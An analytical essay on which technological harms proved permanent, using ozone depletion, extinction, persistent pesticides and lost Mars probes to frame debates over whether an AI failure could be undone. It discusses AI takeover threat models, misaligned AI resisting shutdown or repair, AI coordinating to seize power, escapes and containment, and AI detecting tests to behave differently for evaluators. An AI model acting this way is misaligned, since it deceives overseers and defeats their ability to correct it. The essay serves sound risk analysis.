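# Which technological harms proved permanent, and what they imply for AI

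## What it means for a harm to be permanent

The damage done by technologies has lasted for very different lengths of time. In the late twentieth century, refrigerants and other industrial chemicals thinned the ozone layer, the gas high in the atmosphere that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase those chemicals out, and the layer is healing. Unusual winds let a large hole open over Antarctica in 2026, but NOAA (2026), the US agency for weather and oceans, still expects the layer to recover later this century. The great auk, a flightless seabird of the North Atlantic, is extinct. Hunters killed it first for meat and then, by the 1700s, for the European feather trade. The last confirmed bird died in Iceland in 1844, according to *When dates disagree* (Snyderman, Burgio and colleagues, 2026), though a few may have survived in the north-west Atlantic until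 about 1860.

The ozone layer began to heal once the damage stopped, but nothing anyone did after 1860 could have helped the great auk, which was already extinct. This difference matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because people who work on it disagree about whether anyone could undo a serious AI failure. Some think people could not recover from the first such failure. Others expect people to correct failures as they occur, as they have with most technologies. A third group worries less about a single failure than about societies coming to depend on AI too heavily to remove it. Older technologies offer evidence on all three views, provided that "permanent" means the same thing in each case.

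### Victims, systems and control

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *Irreversibility* (2010) that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time flows one way, and that the concept remains poorly defined. Much of the confusion comes from failing to distinguish harm to victims, harm to a system, and the loss of power to stop the cause.

A harm should not count as permanent just because people died from it. Thinner ozone lets through more ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancers, and the ozone layer's recovery cannot undo the deaths from those cancers. But if deaths were enough, every technology that has ever killed anyone would qualify, including the railway and the gas cooker, and the term would no longer be useful for distinguishing one case from another.

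A harm is recoverable if the affected system, such as a lake, the atmosphere or a bird population, returns to roughly its earlier state, or if people can return it there. This holds even if individual victims never recover. Ozone depletion is recoverable in this sense, even though it has caused deaths.

Whether people can still control a harm is a separate question. A harm has a source, which is the activity that causes it, and usually a stock, which is what has already built up, such as gas in the air, copies of a file or animals in the wild. Governments could shut off the source of ozone depletion because a fairly small number of companies made the chemicals in known factories. Somebody who posts a secret file online may lose the ability to stop it from spreading within hours. People can also lose control long before much damage is visible. Twenty animals released on an island will have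 eaten very little after a year, but may already be too scattered to catch.

Sunstein gives two reasons for caring about irreversibility, and they apply to different kinds of loss. The first is option value, the worth of keeping choices open while the future is uncertain, which is lost when control is lost. The second is that some losses are distinctive, even unique, so no sum of money or substitute good can replace what is gone. The extinction of the auk is a loss of this second kind. A leaked file usually is not, because its owner still has the file and has lost only the ability to decide who else reads it.

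### How long, and at what price

A harm is permanent if nobody can undo it at all, or if nobody can undo it within a human lifetime at a price societies have been willing to pay. The extinction of the great auk is permanent in the first sense, because nobody can at present reverse it. The buildup of carbon dioxide in the air is permanent in the second sense. Machines can already remove the gas, but nobody has paid to run them on anything like the scale of emissions. The distinction matters because much cheaper machines would make the buildup reversible, while no fall in price would bring back a species that nobody knows how to revive.

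Environmental scientists use "irreversible" in two senses, often without saying which they mean. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, found a categorical sense, in which no reversal is possible, and a relative one, in which a change is irreversible only over some span of time that people care about. They examined 91 papers that made substantive use of the concept, and 74.7% of them did not define it.

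Regulators need a stricter definition, because they have to decide which chemicals to restrict. They usually measure persistence by half-life, the time it takes for half of a stock to disappear once nothing more is added. Under the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on pollutants that break down slowly and build up in living things, a government that proposes a new chemical for control can show persistence with a half-life of more than two months in water, or more than six months in soil or sediment. It can also offer other evidence that the chemical lasts long enough to justify attention. European Union law sets different thresholds. In the version on REACH Online's *Persistence* page, they are 40 days for fresh water, 60 for seawater and 120 for soil. A pesticide with a half-life of five months in soil therefore counts as persistent under the European soil threshold but falls short of the treaty's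 six months.

All of these figures are far shorter than a human lifetime. A chemical that barely meets the treaty's soil test falls to a thousandth of its original amount five years after the last application. The treaty's screening also requires evidence that the chemical accumulates in organisms and travels long distances. The legal test therefore identifies substances that last long enough to spread and do harm, which is a much weaker condition than permanence.

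The IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate research, defines irreversibility without a fixed number of years. The glossary in its *annexes and index* calls a disturbed state irreversible on a given time scale if natural recovery "takes substantially longer than the time scale of interest", which the reader has to choose. Buhr and colleagues compare this with the definition in the panel's previous glossary, which measured the recovery time against the time the system took to reach the disturbed state and gave centuries to millennia as the time scale of interest.

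The change of wording can change whether a harm counts as irreversible. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica peaked around 2000, and that a 2022 assessment put the return of Antarctic ozone to its 1980 level at around 2066. Measured from 1980, that is about twenty years of worsening and more than sixty of recovery. Someone using only the older comparison could call the damage irreversible, but someone using the newer wording and concerned with the coming century could not. The damage is also recoverable within a human lifetime, though without much room to spare, since a child born in 2000 would be 66 by then.

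The choice of time span is partly an ethical question. Buhr and colleagues describe two influential studies of climate tipping points that distinguish a "political time horizon" of less than a hundred years from an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. A human lifetime falls within the political horizon. It suits a comparison of what societies have managed to repair, but by that standard a harm can count as permanent even if distant descendants will be free of it.

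Both of the panel's definitions consider only natural recovery and omit the cost of repair, which in practice determines whether a harm is permanent in many cases. Buhr and colleagues write that irreversibility is sometimes a deliberate judgement that an effect is too costly to reverse, and they warn that people can also exaggerate how repairable an ecosystem is to justify a decision they already favour. The repairs that societies have actually paid for and achieved are therefore more useful evidence than a demonstration that some repair is possible in principle.

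### Six routes to permanence

Harms outlast their causes in a handful of ways. A single case may involve several of them.

- Copies that cannot all be recalled. The owner of a leaked document can delete the original and sue the leaker, and strangers will still have it.
- Slow removal. Many countries banned the insecticide DDT, yet the Stockholm Convention's own list of chemicals records its detection in food from all over the world.
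- A crossed threshold. A shallow lake that fertiliser has turned from clear to murky may stay murky after the inflow drops back to its old level, a property called hysteresis: the system does not return along the path by which it changed.
- Self-renewal. Australian sugar researchers released cane toads in 1935 to eat beetles, and the toads have needed no further help from anyone.
- Loss of the original. This is the great auk's route: there is no breeding pair left from which to start again.
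- Entrenchment, in which a technology becomes costly to remove because people, firms and institutions have come to depend on it. A city that has put its homes, shops and jobs a long drive apart cannot quickly give up cars, even if most of its residents would like to.

Entrenchment differs from the others because the source of the harm keeps running. Nothing physical prevents a city from banning cars tomorrow. The IPCC glossary uses a similar term, "lock-in", for a situation in which past developments determine or constrain what a system can become, and it covers institutions and habits as well as infrastructure.

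### The arithmetic of stocks

For slow removal, one formula gives most of what is needed. If a stock starts at $S_0$ and has a half-life of $h$ years, then $t$ years after its source stops the amount left is

$$S(t) = S_0 \times 2^{-t/h}.$$

Dieldrin, a pesticide once commonly used against termites, has a half-life in soil of about five years, according to the Stockholm Convention's list. After fifty years, or ten half-lives, about 0.1% of it remains. If its half-life were a hundred years, about 71% would remain.

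| Half-life | Left after 50 years | Left after 80 years | Years until 1% is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | practically nothing | practically nothing | 3 |
| 5 years | 0.1% | 0.002% | 33 |
| 25 years | 25% | 11% | 166 |
| 100 years | 71% | 57% | 664 |

A stock with a half-life of 25 years shrinks to about a tenth of its original size over an eighty-year human lifetime. A half-life of roughly 25 years is therefore the point at which a significant amount begins to outlast the people who made it. This is only a rule of thumb, because whether the last tenth matters depends on how toxic the substance is, and some stocks have no single half-life. For example, plants and surface waters take up part of the carbon dioxide in the air fairly quickly, but the rest leaves far more slowly.

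The half-life also determines how much accumulates while releases continue. If the same amount is added each year, the stock levels off at about 1.44 times the half-life in years multiplied by the yearly addition. That is about seven years' worth of releases for a five-year half-life and 144 years' worth for a hundred-year half-life. In the hundred-year case, a society that waits for the level to settle before acting will wait for generations and then have a very large stock to clear. It also has to find every source. A ban on dieldrin alone would have left dieldrin accumulating, because aldrin, another pesticide, rapidly turns into dieldrin in the environment.

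A stock that renews itself is different, because it shrinks only if removal outpaces growth. Suppose that a population of released animals grows by 10% a year and that trappers remove 8% a year, with both percentages based on the number alive at the start of the year. Even if the trappers catch thousands of animals, the population grows by 2% a year and doubles in about 35 years. Without trapping, it would double in just over seven. Trapping therefore slows the growth, but it has to continue for ever, and the population is still larger each year. If the trappers remove 12% a year, the population halves in about 34 years.

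Any removal of a pollutant helps, and the stock will fall even if society only stops the source. A breeding population can grow without further releases, so it shrinks only if removal outpaces growth. A modest difference in effort can therefore decide between eradication and permanent spread.

### Where AI comes in

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from its weights, numbers that a computer adjusts during training, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. The weights fit in a file, and anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model. Some developers keep their weights secret, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.

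Engineers already face the question of reversal on a small scale with AI agents, which are systems that pursue a task over many steps by taking actions such as running code or using websites. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) describes software that sorts an agent's proposed actions into five classes, R0 to R4, according to what someone could later restore or compensate for. By default, it requests confirmation before allowing actions in classes R2 to R4. For example, an agent can delete a public message, but people who read it may still know what it said. An agent can also restore an old version of a file and wipe out a colleague's later work. The paper treats reversibility separately from severity because an action that someone can later compensate for may still do serious harm first.

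The same separation matters at the largest scale. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the chance of reaching a permanent end by way of a catastrophe as a product:

$$p_{\text{existential}} = p_{\text{catastrophe}} \times I,$$

where $I$ is the probability that a catastrophe, once it has happened, leads to permanent loss. Take some invented figures. If the chance of a catastrophe is 10% and one catastrophe in five is beyond recovery, the product is 2%. Now suppose that a safety measure prevents half of the recoverable catastrophes and a quarter of the others. The chance of a catastrophe falls to 5.5% and the product to 1.5%, while $I$ rises from 20% to about 27%. The catastrophes that remain are worse on average, yet the world is safer. Comparing values of $I$ alone would give the wrong answer, and for that reason the paper insists on looking at both factors together.

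Anyone who predicts irreversible loss also needs to explain why realistic attempts at restoration would keep failing. For chemicals and toads, the reason is chemistry or breeding. AI may add another reason, because a misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, might try to stop people from switching it off or repairing what it had done.

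## The view that a serious AI failure could not be undone

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has warned for about two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone. *AGI Ruin*, which he published in 2022, lists reasons to expect this. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work that people can. Alignment is the work of making AI pursue the aims its developers intend. Yudkowsky traced most of the danger to the need to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time a failure would be so severe that no one could try again. He thought people would work out which ideas succeed if they had a hundred years and unlimited attempts, but he expected them to have neither.

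Some readers took Yudkowsky to mean that experiments on weaker AI teach nothing. He restated the argument at length in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) to rule out that reading. ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI vastly smarter than humanity. A "curse" is a feature of a project that makes mistakes more likely or harder to repair, such as being novel or out of reach.

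### The argument

1. Developers can experiment only on AI that would leave them alive if the experiment went wrong. Before the critical try, all their evidence therefore comes from systems too weak to kill everyone.
2. AI that could kill everyone will differ from those systems in ways that matter, and its power is one of the differences. A weak AI that reasons correctly will conclude that it could not win a fight with its developers, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of what it would do if it could.
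3. If the developers' methods fail on the critical try, the people who would have corrected the error are dead or powerless.

A plan for surviving superintelligence therefore has to work the first time anyone relies on it, however often people have rehearsed the parts.

The argument depends mostly on the difference between the tests and the real case. Yudkowsky compares it to deciding whom to trust with a billion dollars. Lending someone ten dollars first would reveal little, because a clever thief would return the ten dollars and wait. A commenter on the essay makes the same point about rockets. A rocket does not try to work out whether it is in a test, so engineers can learn something useful by putting a dummy of the right weight in an astronaut's seat. A perfect test record would be much less reassuring if much of the software depended on a setting that was always 1 in tests and 0 only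 with astronauts aboard, and nobody could read the code. The commenter adds that an AI could pass its tests honestly and change its mind later, after meeting ideas that never came up in testing.

### Viking 1

Yudkowsky's most detailed example of a failed repair is Viking 1, a lander that NASA put on Mars in July 1976. NASA expected it to last 90 days, but six years later it was still returning pictures and weather data. Nobody could visit it, though engineers could send it new instructions by radio.

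By then the lander's batteries were wearing out. In *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*, an engineering report from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), Mudgway (1983) writes that battery specialists recommended a new routine that would discharge the batteries to a known voltage instead of for a fixed time. Mudgway dates the transmission of this routine to 19 November 1982, but NASA's later history dates the faulty command to 11 November. The new routine overwrote the computer's stored settings for pointing the main antenna at Earth, and the lander's next expected transmission never arrived.

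The error had left the lander's main antenna pointing the wrong way, and engineers needed that antenna to send a correction. According to Mudgway's account, one of the lander's two radio receivers had already failed, and the other was permanently connected to the main antenna. In January 1982, engineers had prepared for losing the remaining receiver by loading a program that would make the lander transmit unprompted if it heard nothing from Earth for about two months. But that transmission would go out through the same antenna, so the program was of little use once the antenna was pointing the wrong way.

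JPL tried for four months to regain contact. At first its engineers suspected a tripped battery switch. When they discovered the overwritten antenna settings, which would have been good until 1994, they used an old simulation to calculate where the antenna would now point. They found that it would line up with Earth only by luck at particular times. They raised the transmitter's power to 80 kilowatts, when 10 had been enough for a routine contact in September. Three sets of commands in December were useless because someone had left out a required sequence. New software later let them send 30 commands every 20 minutes. The lander should have transmitted on its own in February 1983, but the ground stations received nothing. JPL ended the mission in March.

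Yudkowsky compares a repair mechanism of this kind to the wings of an aeroplane, which hold the plane up but don't remove its weight. Radio updates made Viking 1 easier to fix while they worked, but nobody could reach it on Mars to repair it by hand. A developer who plans to retrain or switch off a misbehaving superintelligence is likewise relying on those controls still working after the failure. There is also a risk that a misaligned AI might disable them on purpose, whereas Viking 1 lost its controls by accident.

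### Mars Observer and the Maginot Line

NASA lost contact with another spacecraft, Mars Observer, in August 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board (1993) found no conclusive evidence of the cause, partly because flight rules required the transmitter to be off at the time. It thought the most probable explanation was that oxidiser had seeped through valves during the eleven-month flight and mixed with fuel in the tubing.

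The American Institute of Physics' *Final Report Issued on Mars Observer Loss* (1994) adds a detail that supports Yudkowsky's case, though he leaves it out. Managers had originally planned to pressurise the fuel tanks five days after launch, but they postponed this until the craft neared Mars because early pressurisation had caused problems on other spacecraft. Valves designed to work for five days then had to work for eleven months, so this sensible precaution probably helped to destroy the craft.

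Yudkowsky's remaining example is the Maginot Line, the forts that France began building along much of its border in 1929, with the First World War in mind. French commanders expected a German army to take at least three days, and more probably a week, to cross the forested Ardennes, which would give them time to move troops there. In May 1940 the Germans crossed quickly, and France fell. The French generals learned where their defences were weak too late to use what they had learned.

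### When nobody is left outside

In all these cases, someone outside the failure could still respond. NASA sent other spacecraft to Mars, and France's allies liberated it in 1944. Yudkowsky accepts that Mars Observer was a single attempt only for the people who built it, and that humanity could try again. He claims that a failure of superintelligence could leave no one outside it to respond.

Philosophers call the risk of such an outcome an existential risk. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts dangers by how many people they affect and by whether the damage is "endurable" or "terminal". Its example of a global but endurable danger is the thinning of the ozone layer. A decade of rule by a Nazi-style empire would be horrific but also endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. An existential risk is both global and terminal, because the bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent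 life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

*Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) distinguishes extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an inescapable dystopia. Large numbers of people could survive in such a dystopia and still be unable to change it, so Yudkowsky's argument requires only that people lose the power to correct the mistake, not that everyone die.

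On both definitions, permanence matters more than the number of deaths. In the Future of Life Institute's interview *The Precipice* (2020), Ord said that the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people, and perhaps one in ten people worldwide. He did not count it as an existential risk, because civilisation did not collapse even in Europe.

The exact definition of existential catastrophe remains open. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves considers whether to define it by lost potential or by lost expected value, which weights the value of each possible future by its probability. Under the expected-value definition, a disaster might qualify even if recovery were still possible, as long as it had become very unlikely.

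### What Yudkowsky does not claim

Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn from weaker AI. He credits physics and earlier missions with getting Mars Observer almost to its destination, and says only that they were not enough. He also denies ever saying that developers must solve alignment by pure theory.

The failure can also be gradual. The leak in Mars Observer probably developed over months, but nobody detected it. The German army crossed the border one battalion at a time, but France could not rebuild its defences before the next one arrived.

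Some mistakes with superintelligence might also be survivable. Yudkowsky compares this to a company that makes athletic shoes, which can redesign a shoe many times but does not get another try if it runs out of money. He gives a similar answer to people who hope that several superintelligences would keep one another in check, saying that this arrangement would also have to work the first time.

### How much carries over

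The argument shows that some AI failures would be final if AI ever becomes able to kill or permanently disempower everyone, but not how likely those failures are. People have succeeded before at things they had to get right the first time. Bostrom counts the first atomic explosion as the first man-made existential risk, because some people at the time worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible. Yudkowsky would reply that physicists understood bombs far better than anyone understands what goes on inside an AI model, and he likens AI developers to medieval alchemists.

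Yudkowsky's examples cannot settle the matter, because he chose them for having failed. Viking 1 also had to land on Mars without a rehearsal there, and it succeeded. Yudkowsky himself writes that space probes succeed more often than not, which he attributes to engineers attempting only what they have good scientific reason to think will work. He believes that nobody has such reasons for superintelligence. He may well be right, but that is a separate claim about the state of AI research and needs its own evidence.

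A commenter named Ryan made a related objection in the discussion under the essay. He wrote that the real disagreement is about how much of what people learn from weaker AI will still hold for stronger AI, and that Yudkowsky's arguments do not establish how much. Another researcher agreed, arguing that the chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe depends heavily on how long people have with weaker systems, how well they use that time, and how closely those systems resemble the later ones. The researchers Paul Christiano and Joe Carlsmith also stress what people can learn from nonfatal failures. Defenders of the essay replied that the issue had always been whether people would learn enough, but both how much they will learn and how much is enough are in dispute.

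The long comment about rockets treats both "first" and "critical" as matters of degree. Sending astronauts to a space station in a capsule identical to ten that have already made the trip is hardly a first try, while the first flight into orbit certainly was. The commenter would put the chance of passing a single critical try at about two in three if the only other problem were ordinary over-optimism. He expects several such tries, however, because each generation of AI will help to build the next. If $p_k$ is the chance of failing try number $k$ after surviving the earlier ones, the chance of surviving $n$ tries is

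$$(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n).$$

With a one-in-three chance of failure each time, the chance of surviving two tries is 4/9, or about 44%. The table extends the calculation with invented rates of learning, always starting from a one-in-three risk.

| Risk at each new try | Chance of surviving 2 tries | Chance of surviving 10 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the try before | 44% | 2% |
| Half that of the try before | 56% | 47% |
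| A tenth of that of the try before | 64% | 64% |

If nothing carries over from one critical try to the next, survival through ten is very unlikely. If each success halves the risk of the next try, the odds of surviving all ten are close to even. Learning between tries cannot raise those odds above two in three, which is the chance of surviving the first try. Only preparation before the first try can raise that limit, and much of that preparation has to be done with weaker AI.

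The commenter suggests that developers could run tests so realistic that the AI cannot tell them from the real case, so that the critical try would be less of a first attempt. They could also add monitoring and layers of backup to make a failure less likely to become a catastrophe. He still puts the chance of failure at 80% or 90% if companies keep racing one another. He places much of his remaining hope in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, because it might reveal a problem while people can still stop. One person replied that a company might continue despite the warning, for fear that a competitor would overtake it.

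## The view that AI failures can be corrected as they occur

People have made most technologies safer by letting them fail, working out why, and fixing them. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to follow the same course, because they doubt that any single failure will be too severe to learn from. Paul Christiano and Joe Carlsmith accept that there may come a point when a failure could not be corrected, but they think people can learn a great deal before then.

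### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that AI is "normal" in the sense that it resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed societies over decades. A company can improve an AI method quickly, but other people still have to build products with it, and a hospital that wants to use one of these products has to test it, retrain its staff and satisfy regulators. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners redesigned them around production lines.

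On this view, harm comes mostly from the use of AI, so it occurs in many separate systems that people can fix individually. An AI system also has to work reliably on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. They compare it to the risk from the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Further measurements resolved the uncertainty.

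In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend building society's capacity to withstand, adapt to and recover from harm (resilience) rather than limiting who can obtain powerful AI (nonproliferation). An AI model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, so they would put the main defences against email fraud in email filters and web browsers. They also worry that if everyone depended on a few approved models, one flaw could affect everyone at once.

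They admit that some of their proposals conflict with controlling a superintelligence. For example, open-weight releases would spread defensive tools and increase competition, but could make a superintelligence harder to contain. They would proceed cautiously and be ready to change course, though nobody can recall a model's weights once others have downloaded them.

### Worms, bug-finding tools and encryption

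Kapoor and Narayanan defended resilience in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. They were responding to the writer Derek Thompson, who thought AI was dangerous enough to justify extraordinary government restrictions on what companies release. They based much of their case on the history of computing.

Internet worms, programs that copy themselves between computers, caused billions of dollars of damage. Software companies responded by paying people to report flaws, testing their products automatically and getting better at distributing fixes. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the transition was painful, that 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines, and that government help with security might have reduced the harm.

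Nobody could recall every copy of a computer worm, but a copy is harmless to a computer whose owner has fixed the flaw the worm exploits. Defenders made the damage recoverable without removing all the copies. Fixing flaws would also work against AI-assisted attacks if a fix exists and people install it in time.

The essay's second case is the fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of inputs to find those that make it fail. Fuzzers have outperformed people at this for years, and anyone can download one. They helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had deeper access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore question whether language models, which improve on these tools, call for extraordinary measures. But a fuzzer only finds failures, and a person must then turn them into attacks. An AI agent can also do some of that work, which makes the comparison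 less reassuring.

The third case is encryption. The US government put export controls on encryption software, proposed guaranteeing itself a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. This is good evidence that restrictions can do harm, but weaker evidence about recovery from disasters, because free access to encryption did not lead to one.

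Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that limits can delay the spread of AI by "a few months" at most, because open-weight models are only that far behind the best closed ones. AI also has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium on which nuclear controls depend. For a longer delay, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and perhaps paid access to closed ones. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather use the time to build defences. For example, someone planning a biological attack needs materials, equipment and tacit knowledge (know-how that people pass on by working together). Governments can monitor the materials whether or not the attacker uses AI.

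They also admit that governments have underinvested in resilience. Building it requires laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, and they think the US federal government is bad at this. Restricting a few companies is easier because the president can act alone. When they wrote, the federal government had taken no concrete action even on transparency rules and audits, which both sides of the debate support.

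Slow adoption makes this problem worse. Kapoor and Narayanan note that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. A hospital that wants to defend itself with AI, however, has to wait for budget, staff and procedures. The delays that give workers time to adapt could therefore leave hospitals, schools and power grids exposed to attack.

### The AI Futures Project's reply

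In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project replied to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. The research group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over the work of improving AI. The group expected AI to begin improving itself in this way within two to ten years, and thought the resulting AI would be capable enough to make most of the limits Narayanan and Kapoor described irrelevant.

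The AI Futures Project argues that the boldest users determine how fast a technology spreads, while Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious. Hospitals were slow to buy AI that predicts sepsis, but in one survey 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions. Another survey found that use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor had already warned against measuring adoption by the number of users. By one estimate, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Both sets of figures could be right, since many people may use AI only a little. The AI Futures Project is more concerned with a few users, above all the AI companies, which can use AI to build better AI without waiting for anyone else to adopt it.

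The group also doubts that ordinary security would stop a superintelligence. A strong password protects an email account from most criminals but not from a determined foreign intelligence service. Spy agencies therefore also check their own staff's loyalty, and the group regards alignment as the equivalent for AI. If an AI guarding a system is misaligned, it might make a deal with the attacker.

The reply compares dismissing speculative risks to March 2020, when some people dismissed the new coronavirus because a pandemic still depended on unproven assumptions. Not knowing whether a risk is real is a poor reason to treat it as zero. Narayanan and Kapoor don't treat it as zero, since they support research and early-warning systems, but they would resist costly restrictions until the evidence is better. The AI Futures Project argues that it could be too late to act by then.

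The group considers Narayanan and Kapoor "75% allies" because both sides want transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. It also grants that their controls might work indefinitely if AI stayed as limited as they expect. The two sides therefore disagree about whether people can correct AI failures largely because they disagree about how capable AI will become.

### Learning before the critical try

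Christiano disagrees with Yudkowsky even though he expects AI to become vastly more capable than people. He led alignment research at OpenAI, where he helped invent a method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, his 2022 reply to *AGI Ruin*, he accused Yudkowsky of blurring two claims. He accepted the first, that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejected the second, that they can learn nothing from experiments and failures before it. Yudkowsky has since disowned the second claim, so the two now disagree about how much people can learn from those experiments and failures.

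Christiano gave several reasons to expect that researchers can learn a lot from weaker AI systems. Developers train AI continuously as it improves, so their methods never have to work across one enormous jump from weak systems to strong ones. Training also favours systems that do impressive things, which makes it hard for an AI to hide its abilities for long. People should therefore see AIs that can do slightly less before any AI can build something like molecular nanotechnology. Researchers can deliberately study deception in these weaker systems. By the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly.

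The argument about hidden abilities does not rule out the hidden intentions that worry Yudkowsky. Christiano himself wrote that an AI with any of a wide range of motives might perform well in training simply to preserve its influence.

Christiano was also pessimistic about institutions. Engineers usually fix a fault because the product doesn't work until they do, but companies can sell useful AI without having solved alignment. Nothing may force them to solve it until it is too late. In his view, this makes the problem much harder for institutions but not much harder scientifically.

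### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

Carlsmith notes in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* that drinking from a new bottle of water is a "critical" try in a trivial sense, because a drinker who was wrong about poison could not learn from the mistake. Nobody worries about this because poison is so unlikely. People landed on the Moon at the first attempt after practising in safer conditions that were similar enough to teach them what they needed. The fear about AI is that no safe test will be similar enough to the real conditions.

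Carlsmith places the critical moment at the point when AI first has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could disempower humanity if it tried. From then on, people's safety depends on what the AI chooses to do. He distinguishes four forms of this advantage.

| Kind of advantage | What it takes to end in disaster | How people might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral: one AI agent could take over alone | That agent tries | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single agent |
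| Coordinated: several agents could take over together | All of them try, and they coordinate | Depend less on AI agents to restrain other agents, and prevent them from coordinating |
| Short-term correlated: people would lose control if several agents sought power at about the same time | All of them seek power within a short period, even without contact | Hardest to avoid, because blocking coordination is not enough |
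| Long-term correlated: people would lose control if several agents sought power over a longer period | All of them seek power within that longer period, even without contact | Notice and correct each case before more occur |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI can ever take over. But the obvious way to restrain one superintelligence is to use others, which could together become strong enough to take over. For example, a company might need a superintelligent defender against a superintelligent hacker, and an army might need AI to face an enemy that has it. People would depend less on such AIs if they used software that does not act as an agent and technology they can check for themselves. Blocking private channels between agents would also help, though Carlsmith doubts it would work against highly superintelligent ones.

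Even agents that never communicate might act at the same time. A war could give many of them an opportunity at once. Agents that see another try to gain power might also follow, either to share in the gains or because they expect people to tighten controls afterwards.

The long-term case is the closest to correcting failures as they occur, but it depends on how often agents escape, how close together the escapes are, and how quickly people contain them. If agents escape at a steady rate of $r$ a year and people need $c$ years to contain each one, the average number at large is $r \times c$. With two escapes a year and two months to contain each, the average is one-third of an agent, so usually none is loose. With a hundred escapes a year, it is about 17. If all hundred escape in the same week, nearly all are loose at once, even though the yearly average is still about 17.

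Carlsmith leaves open how likely any of this is. It depends heavily on whether people can learn enough about an AI's motives while the stakes are still low, which will be harder if the AI is trying to mislead them.

### Christiano's warning in 2026

Someone can believe that people can learn before the critical try and still think they are about to run out of time. In November 2026 Christiano, who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told an audience in Toronto that there was a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He meant that AI would be in charge, and that people could no more stop it than a private citizen could stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells 2026) quotes him as calling a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

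Paul Christiano, speaking as a private citizen in an interview (Patel, 2026), put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than 1%. He saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within that year if developers did not slow down. These are personal judgements, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such numbers have no sound basis because there are no similar past events to calculate them from.

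Christiano's basic picture has changed little. In his 2022 reply, he already wrote that AI had a good chance of "deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity", perhaps in an abrupt coup. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), writes that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing. The pace of AI progress alarmed Christiano in 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

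He also observed that AI systems can notice when they are being tested and are already adjusting their behaviour to suit the evaluator (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). That weakens the case for learning from early trials, though researchers discovered the problem by running such trials.

Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. He thinks developing that protection would take months, possibly six to twelve. Without it, a rival could steal the work of a company that slowed down for safety and overtake it. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that AI methods spread easily, but conclude that restricting them achieves little. A delay of a few months matters much less to someone who expects change to take decades than to someone who thinks superintelligence could be a year away.

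### The normal-technology predictions in 2026

The prediction of slow economic change has held up so far. In their May essay, Kapoor and Narayanan cited Thompson's own figures, which showed average American growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had looked vulnerable. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026), a talk given to historians in November, described people taking up generative AI in an ordinary, even boring, way. These observations are weak evidence against the AI Futures Project's forecast, because it expected the decisive changes to begin inside AI companies.

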